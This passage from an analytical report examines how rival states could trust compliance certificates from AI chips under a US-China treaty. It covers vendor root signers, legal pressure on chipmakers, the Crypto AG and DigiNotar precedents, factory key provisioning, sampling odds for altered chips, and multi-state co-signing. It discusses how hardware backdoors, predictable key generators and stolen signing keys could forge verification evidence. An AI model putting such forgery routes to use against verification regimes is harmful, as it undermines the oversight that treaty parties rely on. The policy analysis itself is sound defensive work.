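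The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said to him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said that the company put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. If he is right, NVIDIA could have added tracking while its trade group was calling it potentially infeasible. That wouldn't prove that the H20 had a backdoor, but it would make NVIDIA's public statements about its chips less reassuring.

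Beijing is officially hostile to the three bills. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported its reaction in July, when senators moved to put them into the defence package. By November, Beijing had repeatedly called the bills attempts to weaponise trade and technology, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told The Korea Times in September that Chinese officials would see any new controls as a breach of the October 2025 trade truce and would retaliate strongly, for example by restricting rare earth exports.

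### Foster's plan for licensed chips

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. This would fill a gap in the Chip Security Act, which, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, would locate diverted chips but could not disable them.

Before the Chip Security Act existed, Reuters reported that Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. The Act included only the tracking. The boot restriction has a better chance in the new Congress, where Foster's party will control both chambers, but he has not published the text of a bill and the president could still veto it.

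A licence check would make the American off switch that China fears a routine part of US law. China could avoid the danger by not buying the chips, but NVIDIA would still be less acceptable to it as a root signer, because the US government would be using the company's firmware to decide which foreign computers may run.

### What each government could order

No published law in either country plainly allows the government to order a chipmaker to certify false keys, but both governments have other ways to pressure chipmakers. The American ones are easier to trace in public records.

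Export licensing is probably the strongest lever the United States has over its chipmakers. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence, or tell a single company by letter that a product now needs one, as it did with NVIDIA's H20 in April 2025. A company whose foreign sales depend on these decisions has reason to cooperate when the government asks for something else.

Courts can also order companies to help. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law, to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple would have had to sign the software for the phone to accept it, which is close to what a government would want from the holder of a GPU firmware key. Apple refused and fought the order publicly. The FBI then found another way into the phone and withdrew, so no higher court decided whether the order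 was lawful.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government secretly direct communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress extended the law to more companies with access to communications equipment. NVIDIA runs cloud services, so parts of its business might be covered. But these directives are for collecting messages, and using one to make a company forge compliance verdicts would be a considerable stretch.

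Informal pressure may matter more than any statute. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 while the board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded, but it has seen the White House help decide who runs the company that holds the root key. American senators have questions about whether Chinese intelligence got close to that company.

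China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader on paper. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, argued in an opinion for Huawei that Chinese law gave the authorities no power to make the company plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered less than the lack of any court in which a company could successfully resist the security services. Clarke's argument seems stronger for treaty purposes, because a rival government needs to know what Huawei would do when asked, and it can't learn that from the wording of the statute.

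Article 31 of China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, forbids cryptography officials from demanding source code from companies that make commercial encryption products. But Article 26 requires products that affect national security to be tested and certified before sale, which gives the state influence over the design of a chip's signing system. Under the Electronic Signature Law, a certificate from a foreign authority has the same legal effect as a Chinese one only after government approval. That approval depends on reciprocity or an international agreement, and a treaty on AI chips could serve as the agreement.

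Apple could refuse an order in open court and a Chinese company probably could not, but this difference is only partly reassuring because both legal systems can impose secrecy on matters of national security. Either government could also get a company's cooperation without compulsion if its managers thought that deceiving the other side was patriotic.

### A cipher company with secret owners

Governments have been spied on through secure equipment they bought from outside suppliers. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold governments cipher machines to protect diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the firm for about $5.75 million, and they had its machines built with weakened algorithms so that they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought the company's equipment over the decades. The BND sold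 its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the ownership in 2020, using internal histories from the two agencies.

Crypto AG's customers had warnings that its machines might be rigged. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen on that suspicion in 1992 and held him for nine months, but resumed buying soon after releasing him, according to the CIA's history. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, apparently because they suspected its ties to the West. So China has already faced a version of this decision, and it was right to be cautious.

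The case shows that a company can secretly work for an intelligence agency for 48 years while trading normally, and that a headquarters in a neutral country proves little about who controls a company. It is limited evidence about chips, because Crypto AG's algorithms were secret, while digital signature algorithms are public and cryptographers have attacked them for decades. A weakness like Crypto AG's would be hard to hide in a certificate chain but much easier to hide in closed firmware. The CIA's eavesdropping also left no trace for customers to find, whereas a false certificate is a signed record of the fraud.

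### A root signer that lost control

DigiNotar, a Dutch root signer for websites, was an honest company as far as anyone knows, and the Dutch government relied on its certificates. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its network and in July issued at least 531 false certificates, including one dated 10 July that covered every Google site. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and told neither the public nor the browser makers.

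Someone then used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, almost all of them Iranian. The fraud was discovered in late August, when an Iranian user asked about a warning in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had shown the warning because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of the authorities that Google used. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, the Dutch government took over its operations, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

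DigiNotar's status service made matters worse because it returned "good" for any unrevoked certificate, including those the company had no record of issuing. A treaty's verifiers would have to insist on a service that confirms only certificates it has on record.

A third party could likewise break into a chip signer even if the chipmaker and its government both behaved well. A factory's signing equipment has to run all day, so it is more exposed than a root key in a vault. A break-in would also be harder to detect. Google knew which certificates for its own sites were genuine, but a verifying state has no independent list of genuine NVIDIA device keys, so one could go unnoticed for much longer than seven weeks.

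### A Chinese root that lost its place

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) runs China's national internet domain, .cn, and in 2015 the main browsers also accepted it as a root signer. On 20 March 2015 Google found unauthorised certificates for several of its own domains. They came from MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company to which CNNIC had issued an intermediate certificate. MCS had put the certificate's key in a device that intercepted its staff's web traffic.

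Google announced on 1 April that its products would stop trusting CNNIC's roots, with a temporary exception for existing customers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took a milder step the next day. It refused certificates dated 1 April or later, kept accepting older ones, and let CNNIC reapply. CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible".

The American companies appear to have expelled the Chinese authority for careless signing, not because it was Chinese. Nobody showed that the Chinese government had ordered the false certificates, but the browser makers didn't need proof of that, because they punish such carelessness by any authority. They later withdrew trust from the certificates of Symantec, an American company, over its own failures.

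The CNNIC case shows that a verifier's ability to punish a root signer depends heavily on how easily it can stop relying on that signer. Google could drop CNNIC because a website can get a new certificate from another authority in a few hours. An AI chip's certificate comes from its maker, and NVIDIA does not accept outside certificates for some of its parts. A state that dropped NVIDIA's root would lose its evidence about every NVIDIA chip at once, so it would be tempted to overlook a first offence.

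### The case for accepting a vendor root

Both countries have long run sensitive systems on foreign chips. Chinese government offices used Intel and AMD processors for decades, and Beijing did not publish purchasing guidelines steering them towards approved domestic ones until December 2023. American agencies can still buy equipment containing SMIC chips until a ban starts in 2027. If governments can accept these risks in their own offices, perhaps they could accept a rival's chipmaker as a witness.

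A government that runs foreign chips accepts a risk of spying and sabotage, but that doesn't show it would believe a foreign company about the behaviour of the company's own government. A ministry that uses a foreign processor can cut it off from the internet, watch its traffic and keep the most secret work elsewhere. None of these precautions helps a verifying state, which has only the signed file.

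A better argument is that forging would hurt NVIDIA's business. It sells to governments and companies worldwide, and many of them would hesitate to buy from it again if it had faked certificates for Washington. DigiNotar's collapse shows how quickly a signer can fail once it loses trust. But the threat of lost sales deters only fraud that is likely to be caught, and Crypto AG kept selling for more than 25 years after its salesman's arrest. NVIDIA also has few sales left to lose in China. It has stopped selling H200s there and has told investors to expect no Chinese revenue, according to Eastland, while the US government controls its export licences everywhere else.

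I find the argument from low stakes the most persuasive, but it works only for modest agreements. Suppose the two states ran a one-year pilot in which each reported on a single declared data centre, with no limits on training. Either state would gain almost nothing from a false report. The vendor's root is already in place, and engineers on both sides would learn how the reporting works in practice. The danger is that the arrangement would become permanent, and that a later treaty with real limits would rely on a root that nobody had chosen for that purpose.

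### When acceptance is plausible

The easiest case is the United States verifying American chips in China. NVIDIA has little motive to help China cheat, so the United States could accept NVIDIA's root unchanged. China could limit its risks by refusing firmware updates until its engineers had examined them, if the treaty allowed the delay. But NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market is falling, so this case applies to a smaller part of China's chips.

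For each country's own chips, the other country would plausibly accept the chipmaker as root signer only if the verdicts supplement other evidence. A vendor's root may be good enough if inspectors can count the chips and test a sample of them, and if a false verdict would not give the cheating country a decisive lead. As the stakes rise, inspectors have to find out more for themselves, and the vendor's signature adds less.

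A US root would also need some legal separation from export enforcement. NVIDIA could use separate keys for treaty verdicts and for location checks, as it already does for device certificates and reference values on its networking products. A promise from NVIDIA to keep them separate would not be enough, because Commerce could change what it requires. Congress would have to write the separation into law, but in December 2026 it was preparing to give Commerce more power over the same chips. China would have to offer something comparable for Huawei, such as a published exemption from Article 7 for treaty signing. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the security services were honouring it.

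## What must a signer check at the factory before certifying a chip?

A signer should check that the private key is inside a genuine chip, that nobody has a copy of it, and that the chip matches a design the treaty parties have accepted. Signing doesn't establish any of this, because the signing machine takes a file containing a public key and returns a certificate even if the file came from a laptop. A Chinese official who ran the machine for an American chipmaker would only be confirming that someone had sent a file. Beijing would have more reason to trust the official's signature than NVIDIA's only if the official had watched what happened before the file arrived.

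### Where the key comes from

Provisioning is the factory step in which a chip receives or generates its device key and gets its certificate. Factories usually do this with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores signing keys and signs without revealing them.

The HSM can also make the chip's secret, which factory equipment then writes into the chip. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, calls this injection. The HSM encrypts the secret so that only the chip can read it, which protects it from the test equipment in between. But whoever controls the HSM could keep a copy. Under a treaty, a chipmaker with a copy could forge evidence of compliance, and a verifying state with a copy could use a real chip's key to sign false evidence that the inspected state had broken the treaty.

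OpenTitan also lets the chip generate its own secrets and send out only the public key. In Caliptra, an open design for a small security block inside a larger chip, the chip can draw a 512-bit random number as the secret seed for its device key, or an HSM can supply the seed from outside, according to the Open Compute Project's specification. Generating secrets on the chip suits a treaty better because a foreign signer never has them.

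The secrecy of the device keys depends on the chip's random number generator. A designer could build a generator that encrypts a counter with a key the designer knows. The output would pass statistical tests for randomness, and the designer could recompute every device key without access to the chips.

A chip can also derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences in its silicon, such as the state in which each memory cell settles when the power comes on. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The chip measures the differences whenever it needs the key, so there is no stored key for an attacker to scan while the power is off. Petrie and Aarne caution that the key still passes through wires and registers while the chip uses it, where an attacker might read it with a microscopic probe or a laser. The name "unclonable" is misleading for treaty purposes because, although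 nobody can easily make a second chip with the same variations, anyone who learns the key can use it on a laptop.

| Source of the key | Who could have a copy | What a foreign witness would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Injected from an HSM | Whoever controls the HSM | That the HSM keeps no copy and never gives two chips the same secret |
| Generated on the chip | A designer who made the generator predictable, or anyone who reads the chip before its debug connection closes | The generator's design, and that the connection closes |
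| Derived from physical variation | Anyone who reads the key while the chip is using it | The measuring circuit, and that no factory test reveals its output |

One way to avoid relying on a single source of randomness would be to derive the key from two random numbers, one from the chip and one from a foreign witness. Neither the designer nor the witness could then work out the key without both numbers.

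### Proving that the chip has the key

To get its certificate, the chip sends a request that contains its public key and is signed with the matching private key. The signature proves that the sender has the private key, but a laptop could send the same kind of request.

OpenTitan and Caliptra add a second check. The chip and the hardware security module (HSM) share a secret, which the chip uses to compute a code over its signing request. The HSM refuses to sign if the code is wrong. The Open Compute Project added this protection in Caliptra 2.0 because in version 1.0 an intruder in the supply chain could have submitted their own request.

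The authentication check protects a chipmaker from its suppliers, but it does much less for a foreign state that suspects the chipmaker. The chipmaker controls how the shared secret gets into the chip, and anyone who knows that secret can produce a valid code on a laptop. OpenTitan's public documentation omits the details of this step, so a rival government would have to ask for the information it most needs to examine.

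A foreign signer would therefore need staff at the factory to see the chip in the test socket, inspect the test machine, and make sure that the HSM accepted requests only from that machine. Placing the HSM in the factory would not be enough if it were connected by an ordinary network cable, because it would receive the same files as an HSM on another continent.

### From wafer to certificate

Most of a chip's manufacture happens before the signing, so a witness who attends only the signing misses it. The stages below follow OpenTitan's documentation and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. NVIDIA's procedure may differ.

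1. **Fabrication.** The foundry prints the same circuit many times on each silicon wafer, using a set of patterns called masks. The chips have no identity yet. A witness could compare the masks with the agreed design and record how many wafers enter the line.

2. **Wafer test.** A machine touches probes to each chip to find the faulty ones. An OpenTitan chip receives an identifier here, along with passwords that will reopen its test mode later, and the factory can lock it for transport. A witness should keep a copy of the identifiers.

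3. **Packaging.** A packaging plant joins the processor to its memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips need, and that nobody else offers it at a comparable scale or yield. This makes packaging a good place to count.

4. **Provisioning.** At final test, the test machine writes the chip's permanent settings into fuses, including its secret seed and the fingerprints of the keys that may sign its firmware. The chip then produces its certificate request, and the HSM checks and signs it. The witness should read those fingerprints, because they determine whose firmware the chip will accept. Caliptra can also store the fingerprint of an owner's key and then refuse any firmware that lacks either the maker's signature or the owner's. A treaty might give that second key to the verifying state,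 though the state could then block updates that its rival needed.

5. **Locking.** The test machine moves the chip into its production state, which closes most debug access. The chip can't go back, because the state is recorded in fuses. In the CHIPS Alliance's sequence the HSM signs before this happens, so a witness who left after the signing would not know whether the factory ever locked the chip. The holders of certain keys can still reopen debugging on a locked chip, and the witness would need to know who they are.

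6. **Shipping.** The chip goes to a board factory and then to a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes tracking every relevant chip up to its installation in a controlled facility.

At the end of each day, the witness could check that every certificate matches an identifier recorded at wafer test and a packaged chip that passed final test. This would stop the fraud with 1,000 software keys described earlier, because those keys would not match any chips. The factory could still certify 1,000 real chips and let someone steal them from a lorry, so counting has to continue after the chips leave the factory.

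OpenTitan's designers don't trust the foundry or the packaging and test company to keep secrets, but they assume the two won't work together to defeat the authentication step. That assumption is reasonable when a chipmaker buys from separate suppliers. It is much weaker when TSMC does both jobs, or when one government has power over both companies, as Beijing would for a chip made and packaged in China.

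Getting witnesses into a chip factory may be harder than deciding where to station them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection of chip factories, with inspectors, cameras and staff interviews, as highly feasible within a year. That may be right about the methods, but to watch NVIDIA's chips being made, a Chinese witness would have to work inside TSMC's factories, the most valuable in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own, so Taiwan would probably refuse. American witnesses would need access to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that Washington has spent years trying to hold back.

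Moving only the last stages might be a workable compromise. Chips can travel locked, so a chipmaker could send them to a site open to both countries' staff and do the final test, provisioning and locking there. The verifying state's staff would not have watched the fabrication, so they would have to find any hidden changes by examining finished chips.

### The oversight that Aarne and Petrie propose

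The most detailed plan for supervising production comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to their technical report. They wrote it for the small processor that would check an AI chip's compliance, but much of it would work for any chip that signs verdicts:

- A party other than the manufacturer tests every processor. This could be an international body, several states, or both.
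- Chance decides which testing facility each processor goes to, and which customer receives each finished device.
- Cameras run continuously, and staff from each major bloc are on site, for example one person per bloc at any time.
- Inspectors take a small random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000, and test it much more thoroughly. They check that the self-disabling mechanism works, and take detailed images of the chip to compare it with the design.

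The measures are meant to overlap. An attacker would have to tamper with the production machines without the on-site staff noticing, steer the altered chips to a test facility that it had also corrupted, and then rely on luck to keep them all out of the sample. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely hard even for a few chips, but no state has yet run a chip line this way. They suggest paying intelligence agencies to try to break the process, which would give better evidence than anyone's opinion.

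Some of these protections are weaker when the cheat is a government. Random delivery to customers stops a criminal from buying up a bad batch, but if every customer is an American company, the US government could collect the altered chips afterwards. The random assignment also needs numbers that neither bloc controls. Each bloc could submit a sealed number, and the two could be opened and combined, so that the result would be unpredictable as long as one bloc was honest. Aarne and Petrie also want to check factory staff for ties to intelligence agencies, which might be awkward to apply to the witnesses.

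### What a sample would catch

Suppose an attacker gets *n* altered chips onto the line and inspectors pick each chip independently with probability *p*. Each altered chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and inspectors pick at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

This expression gives the probability that at least one altered chip is sampled. Aarne and Petrie mistakenly call it the probability that none is in a footnote, but they use it correctly to conclude that there is a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000.

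They also suggest that inspectors could save money by doing the most thorough imaging on only part of the sample. The last column below assumes that one sampled chip in ten is imaged this way, which lowers the chance of detecting any alteration that only imaging would reveal.

| Altered chips | Chance that at least one is sampled (*p* = 1/1,000) | Chance that at least one is imaged (*p* = 1/10,000) |
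|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

These detection rates are upper limits, because inspectors may not always recognise an altered chip when they sample one. Whether the rates are high enough depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who altered 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used to train V3, would face an 87% chance of having at least one sampled. But Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model from a protected system, and a single chip has a 0.1% chance of being sampled.

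Inspectors could sample more chips, but they would need to test about 3% to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips. If the tests destroyed the chips, a factory making a million a year would lose about 30,000 of them, compared with 1,000 at the original rate of 0.1%.

A flaw in the masks would be in every chip, so any sample would contain it. The inspectors' difficulty would then be recognising it.

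### Open designs

Inspectors can only compare a chip with its design if they have the design. The designs of OpenTitan and Caliptra are public, unlike NVIDIA's. Anyone can read the source code that describes their circuits, run it in simulation, and study the firmware. NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft have all contributed to Caliptra, so the industry is already familiar with public chip designs. Caliptra also covers only about a quarter of a square millimetre, compared with about 814 square millimetres for an H100.

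A published design can still contain a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two public encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator, the part that matters most when chips make their own keys. Aarne and Petrie propose that engineers from the rival states review a design together and justify each choice, or jointly write a new one if suspicion remains.

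A published design also can't show what the factory made. The chipmaker turns the source code into a physical layout, the foundry turns the layout into silicon, and changes are possible at either step. The Open Compute Project leaves much of this outside Caliptra's scope, including integration at the foundry, analogue circuits, physical protections, and testing after manufacture. Two chips could both truthfully carry the Caliptra name but use different sources of random noise to generate their keys.

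Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the open design. This should reveal added wires or circuits but could miss smaller changes. In 2013, a team led by Georg Becker showed that altering only the chemical doping of a few transistors could weaken a random number generator modelled on Intel's without visibly changing the wiring. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope, so scans can catch them with the right kind of imaging. Petrie and Aarne also consider FPGAs, chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. These have a regular structure that may be easier to check, and a manufacturer has trouble hiding something useful in a chip without knowing which configuration it will run.

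Caliptra sits inside a larger chip, and in one of its two modes that chip measures its own firmware and passes the results to Caliptra to sign. Even a perfect copy of Caliptra would then sign false measurements if the GPU supplied them. The treaty parties would therefore also have to inspect the part of the GPU that supplies the measurements, which is proprietary on NVIDIA GPUs.

### Two processors from rival blocs

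If neither side can verify the other's factory, each could supply its own security processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which everything passes through two processors that follow the same specification, one designed and made by each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks. The two processors would presumably have separate keys, so the verifying state could rely on a signature from the processor its own bloc made.

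The advantage of a second processor is that a backdoor in one would not be enough to fake a verdict. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the result, provided they believed that the two would not collude. Aarne and Petrie give an example, not an estimate, in which the second processor raises overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which would add $1,500 to a $30,000 chip. In their technical report, they guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support, so a treaty would probably need that support.

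Most objections are about what a rival's processor could do besides checking. It would handle data from secret training runs, so the owner would have to make sure it could not send anything out. It could also stop the chip just by reporting a different result. A third processor would allow a two-to-one vote, but the two blocs would have to agree on who should make it. If both processors get their information from the same GPU and that GPU reports false data, both will reach the same wrong verdict.

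The part that compares the two outputs also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie propose either a single enclosure that both blocs trust or one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. If the Chinese processor came from SMIC, the US purchasing ban that starts in December 2027 would probably keep federal agencies from buying the boards.

### Chips already in data centres

Most of these safeguards would arrive too late for the first chips a treaty covered. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1–4 years to build changes into all the leading AI chips, and another 2.7–3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. So for perhaps four to eight years, a treaty would have to rely on many chips certified only by their maker.

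The treaty parties could start with a census of AI chips. Aarne and Petrie expect good coverage, because a few large companies own most of the chips and chipmakers keep sales records. They accept that a census could not rule out a government's having a secret data centre.

A new authority could then certify each chip again, which engineers call enrolment. Under a draft Open Compute Project specification, the chip requests a certificate for one of its keys and signs the request, together with a fresh random number, using another key that already has a certificate. The new authority checks this and issues its own certificate. From then on, verifiers can rely on the new authority, and a later break-in at the chipmaker's signer would not affect chips already enrolled. But at enrolment the new authority still depends on the chipmaker's certificate for evidence that the chip is genuine.

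NVIDIA's external roots of trust would not store the new certificates, but the verifying state could keep them in its own database. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar approach for new chips, in which each party monitoring the factory publishes its own table of keys so that outsiders can compare the tables.

Enrolment in person would detect software keys if the inspectors could be sure the answer came from the chip in front of them. The data centre's computer could forward the request to another machine, so they would have to take the chip out or connect it to equipment they had brought. At five minutes per chip, 20 teams working eight hours a day would need about 52 days for 100,000 chips.

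Even then the inspectors would know only that the chip held the key on the day they checked it. They would not know whether the factory had copied the key years earlier, or whether the owner had since extracted it. A server with a copy of the key could sign verdicts as if it were the chip, and the new certificate would make those verdicts look more trustworthy.

Caliptra lets a chip's owner add a second identity key that someone who stole the factory seed could not compute. When the chip arrives, the owner burns extra random data into its one-time fuses, and the chip derives the new key from both the seed and this data. The Open Compute Project warns that the thief might still pose as the chip during enrolment, so the owner needs other evidence that the chip is the real one.

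Caliptra is designed to protect a chip's owner, but under a treaty the owner is the party under inspection. If the inspected state chose the extra data used to make the new key and also had the factory seed, it could compute that key and sign anything. The data would have to come from the verifying state, or from a generator that inspectors trusted, and stay secret from the chip's owner. A second-hand chip might have no unused fuses left to hold the data, and chips without this feature would keep their original keys.

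Aarne and Petrie also hope manufacturers could recall some older chips and fit them with new security hardware. The new part could come from a supervised factory, where both sides would watch it generate its key. But its certificate would cover only that part, and an owner might unplug it from the GPU and attach it to something else. Aarne and Petrie would seal the two together in tamper-evident enclosures, and inspectors would have to open a sample of racks to check them.

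## Could several states each sign every chip's certificate?

Several states could each sign a certificate for the same chip, and existing standards for device certificates already allow this. The main drawback is political, because any state whose signature the treaty requires can refuse to sign and so keep new chips from being accepted as valid. If states can't accept this, a weaker option is for each to keep its own root signer and recognise the others', as they already do for electronic passports.

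### National roots and the passport directory

An electronic passport's chip holds the traveller's details and a digital signature over them. Each issuing state runs a country signing authority as its root signer. The authority certifies a small number of document signers, which sign the data in individual passports. At the border, a machine reads the chip, checks the signature, and follows the certificates up to the issuing state's root.

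A machine that checks these certificates needs a reliable copy of every state's root certificate. More than 140 states and other bodies issue electronic passports, according to *ePassport Basics*, a guide from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. If 140 issuers swapped certificates in pairs, they would need 9,730 exchanges. ICAO runs a shared directory instead, which Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026) presents as a replacement for "complex and error-prone bilateral agreements".

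The directory had 107 participants after Brunei joined in September 2025, according to ICAO. The United States joined in November 2007 and China a year later, and both sit on the directory's board. Russia and Iran also take part. The German company Bundesdruckerei ran the directory for ten years and handed it to another company, Netrust, in 2026. The operator distributes certificates but doesn't sign members' passports, so members don't have to trust it very much.

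ICAO also publishes a Master List of national root certificates. The version of 15 July 2026 contains 579, because states replace their keys while older passports are still valid. ICAO includes only certificates that members have sent through diplomatic channels, and it signs the list under the United Nations' signing authority. Each state that uses the list must set its own rules for trusting its certificates.

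An AI treaty could copy most of this. The United States would run a root for American chips, China would run one for Chinese chips, and the two would exchange certificates through their embassies. Each government would then be responsible for false certificates issued in its name and could not blame a company. But a shared directory would help only if its members used it. In 2018, two US senators complained that American border officers still lacked the software to verify passport signatures, more than ten years after the country joined the passport directory.

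### Why passports are a poor model

A state that issues a passport vouches for the traveller, but other states don't have to rely on its word. They can demand a visa, take fingerprints or turn the traveller away. The issuing state also gains nothing by lying about most travellers. When it does have a reason to lie, its signature doesn't show that the passport's details are true. British police said that the two Russians they suspected of the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury had travelled on genuine Russian passports, probably under false names that a check of the passports' authenticity would not have exposed.

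Under an AI treaty with national roots, each state would vouch for its own compliance. An American root would certify the American chips that report on American data centres, so the state with the most to gain from a false report would also run the root. China could reject the report, but it would then have no evidence. False device certificates could also do more damage than false passports, because a false passport gets one person across a border, while a thousand false certificates could hide a training cluster.

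National roots would be good enough where a state checks its own country's chips abroad, as when the United States checks NVIDIA chips in China. When a state's own chips are inspected at home, the verifying state needs a signature from someone the inspected state doesn't control.

### Three signatures on one chip

In co-signing, several authorities each put their own separate signature on the same device key. The usual certificate format has room for only one issuer, so in practice each authority issues its own certificate for that key. Suppose the United States, China and Brazil (chosen only for illustration) co-sign every AI chip:

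1. At the final factory test, the chip generates its device key and outputs the public half.
2. Each authority sends the chip a new random number. The chip returns a request that contains its public key, its serial number and the three random numbers, signed with its private key to prove possession.
3. Each authority compares the request with what its own staff saw on the production line. Without that check, three authorities would be signing the same unverified file.
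4. Each authority signs a certificate with its own hardware security module. No authority needs another's key, and they can sign on different days.
5. The chip stores the three certificates next to the chipmaker's, or the treaty parties keep them in a database.
6. Months later, the chip signs a compliance verdict once. The verifying state follows three chains of certificates from the chip's key to three different roots.

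The verifying state then applies an acceptance rule that specifies which signatures a chip needs. The rule could require all three signatures, any two or, with more signers, those of both powers plus one other.

A chip's three certificates have to name the same key. Otherwise, a dishonest American authority could certify a laptop, pair that certificate with a real chip's Chinese certificate, and claim that the laptop had both signatures.

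China and the United States both need to be among the required signers. For a chip in an American data centre, China's signature stops the United States from certifying fake chips that report compliance. The American signature stops China from certifying a laptop as an American chip and using it to fake evidence of a violation. For chips in China, the roles are reversed.

### When a signer refuses, gets hacked or cheats

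Brazil's signature may look unnecessary, since each power could rely on its own. Its value becomes clear when a key is stolen.

| Event | All three must sign | Both powers must sign | Any two must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| China refuses to sign new chips | No new chips accepted | No new chips accepted | New chips accepted |
| Brazil refuses to sign new chips | No new chips accepted | New chips accepted | New chips accepted |
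| A criminal steals one authority's key | Forgery fails | Forgery fails | Forgery fails |
| The United States steals China's key | Forgery fails | Forgery succeeds | Forgery succeeds |
| The United States and Brazil collude | Forgery fails | Forgery fails | Forgery succeeds |
| The United States and China collude | Forgery fails | Forgery succeeds | Forgery succeeds |

If a certificate needs only American and Chinese signatures, the United States can fake its own compliance by stealing China's signing key. Intelligence agencies would certainly try. If a third state must also sign, they would have to steal keys from two foreign authorities or corrupt them. The third signature also protects other treaty members from a secret deal between the two powers.

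**Refusal.** Suppose the rule requires all three signatures and China refuses to sign during a dispute. After a month, a company that makes a million chips a year would have about 82,000 uncertified chips, worth about $2.5 billion at $30,000 each, the price Aarne and Petrie use in an example. The chips would still work, but the treaty might count them as undeclared. The United States could retaliate by refusing to sign Huawei's chips, though the country that makes more chips has more to lose. The treaty could limit the harm by giving unsigned chips a provisional status for, say, 90 days while inspectors examine them.

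Withdrawing signatures is more dangerous than withholding them, because an authority that could revoke its certificates at will could discredit every chip its rival already owned. A treaty could let one state block a new chip but require two to decertify an existing one. A state that suspected a stolen key would then have the right to an immediate inspection of the chip, but could not disqualify it alone.

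**Hacking.** If an intruder broke into Brazil's signing system and certified 5,000 keys that exist only in software, the forgeries would fail under every rule in the table because they would have only Brazil's signature. They would also be easy to find. The three authorities are supposed to certify identical lists of keys, so a daily comparison would show 5,000 that only Brazil had signed. A single vendor root has no second list to compare. Brazil could then create a new key and re-sign the genuine chips from its records, but under the all-three rule no chip would be acceptable until Brazil finished.

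If the United States and Brazil cheat together, the any-two rule lets them certify as many phantom chips as they like. China would not accept this rule, because it could lose its only protection through no fault of its own.

If a treaty has *n* signers and requires any *m* of them to sign, a forger needs *m* dishonest or compromised signers, while *n* − *m* + 1 signers can block a chip by refusing. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a given *n*, making forgery harder makes obstruction easier. With three signers, if all three must sign, it takes three to forge a certificate and one to block a chip; if any two are enough, it takes two to do either.

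With more signers, the rule can treat the two powers differently from the other states. Suppose three other states take part and each certificate needs signatures from both powers and any one of the three. One of the three could then refuse to sign without blocking the certificate. But a forger who already had both powers' keys would need to break into only the least secure of the three. If each had an independent 2% chance a year of a serious break-in (an invented figure), the chance of at least one break-in would be 5.9%. Requiring two of the three would cut the chance of enough break-ins to about 0.1%, and one of them refusing still couldn't block a certificate. This kind of rule seems the best compromise, although it leaves each power with a veto.

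### Room for extra certificates

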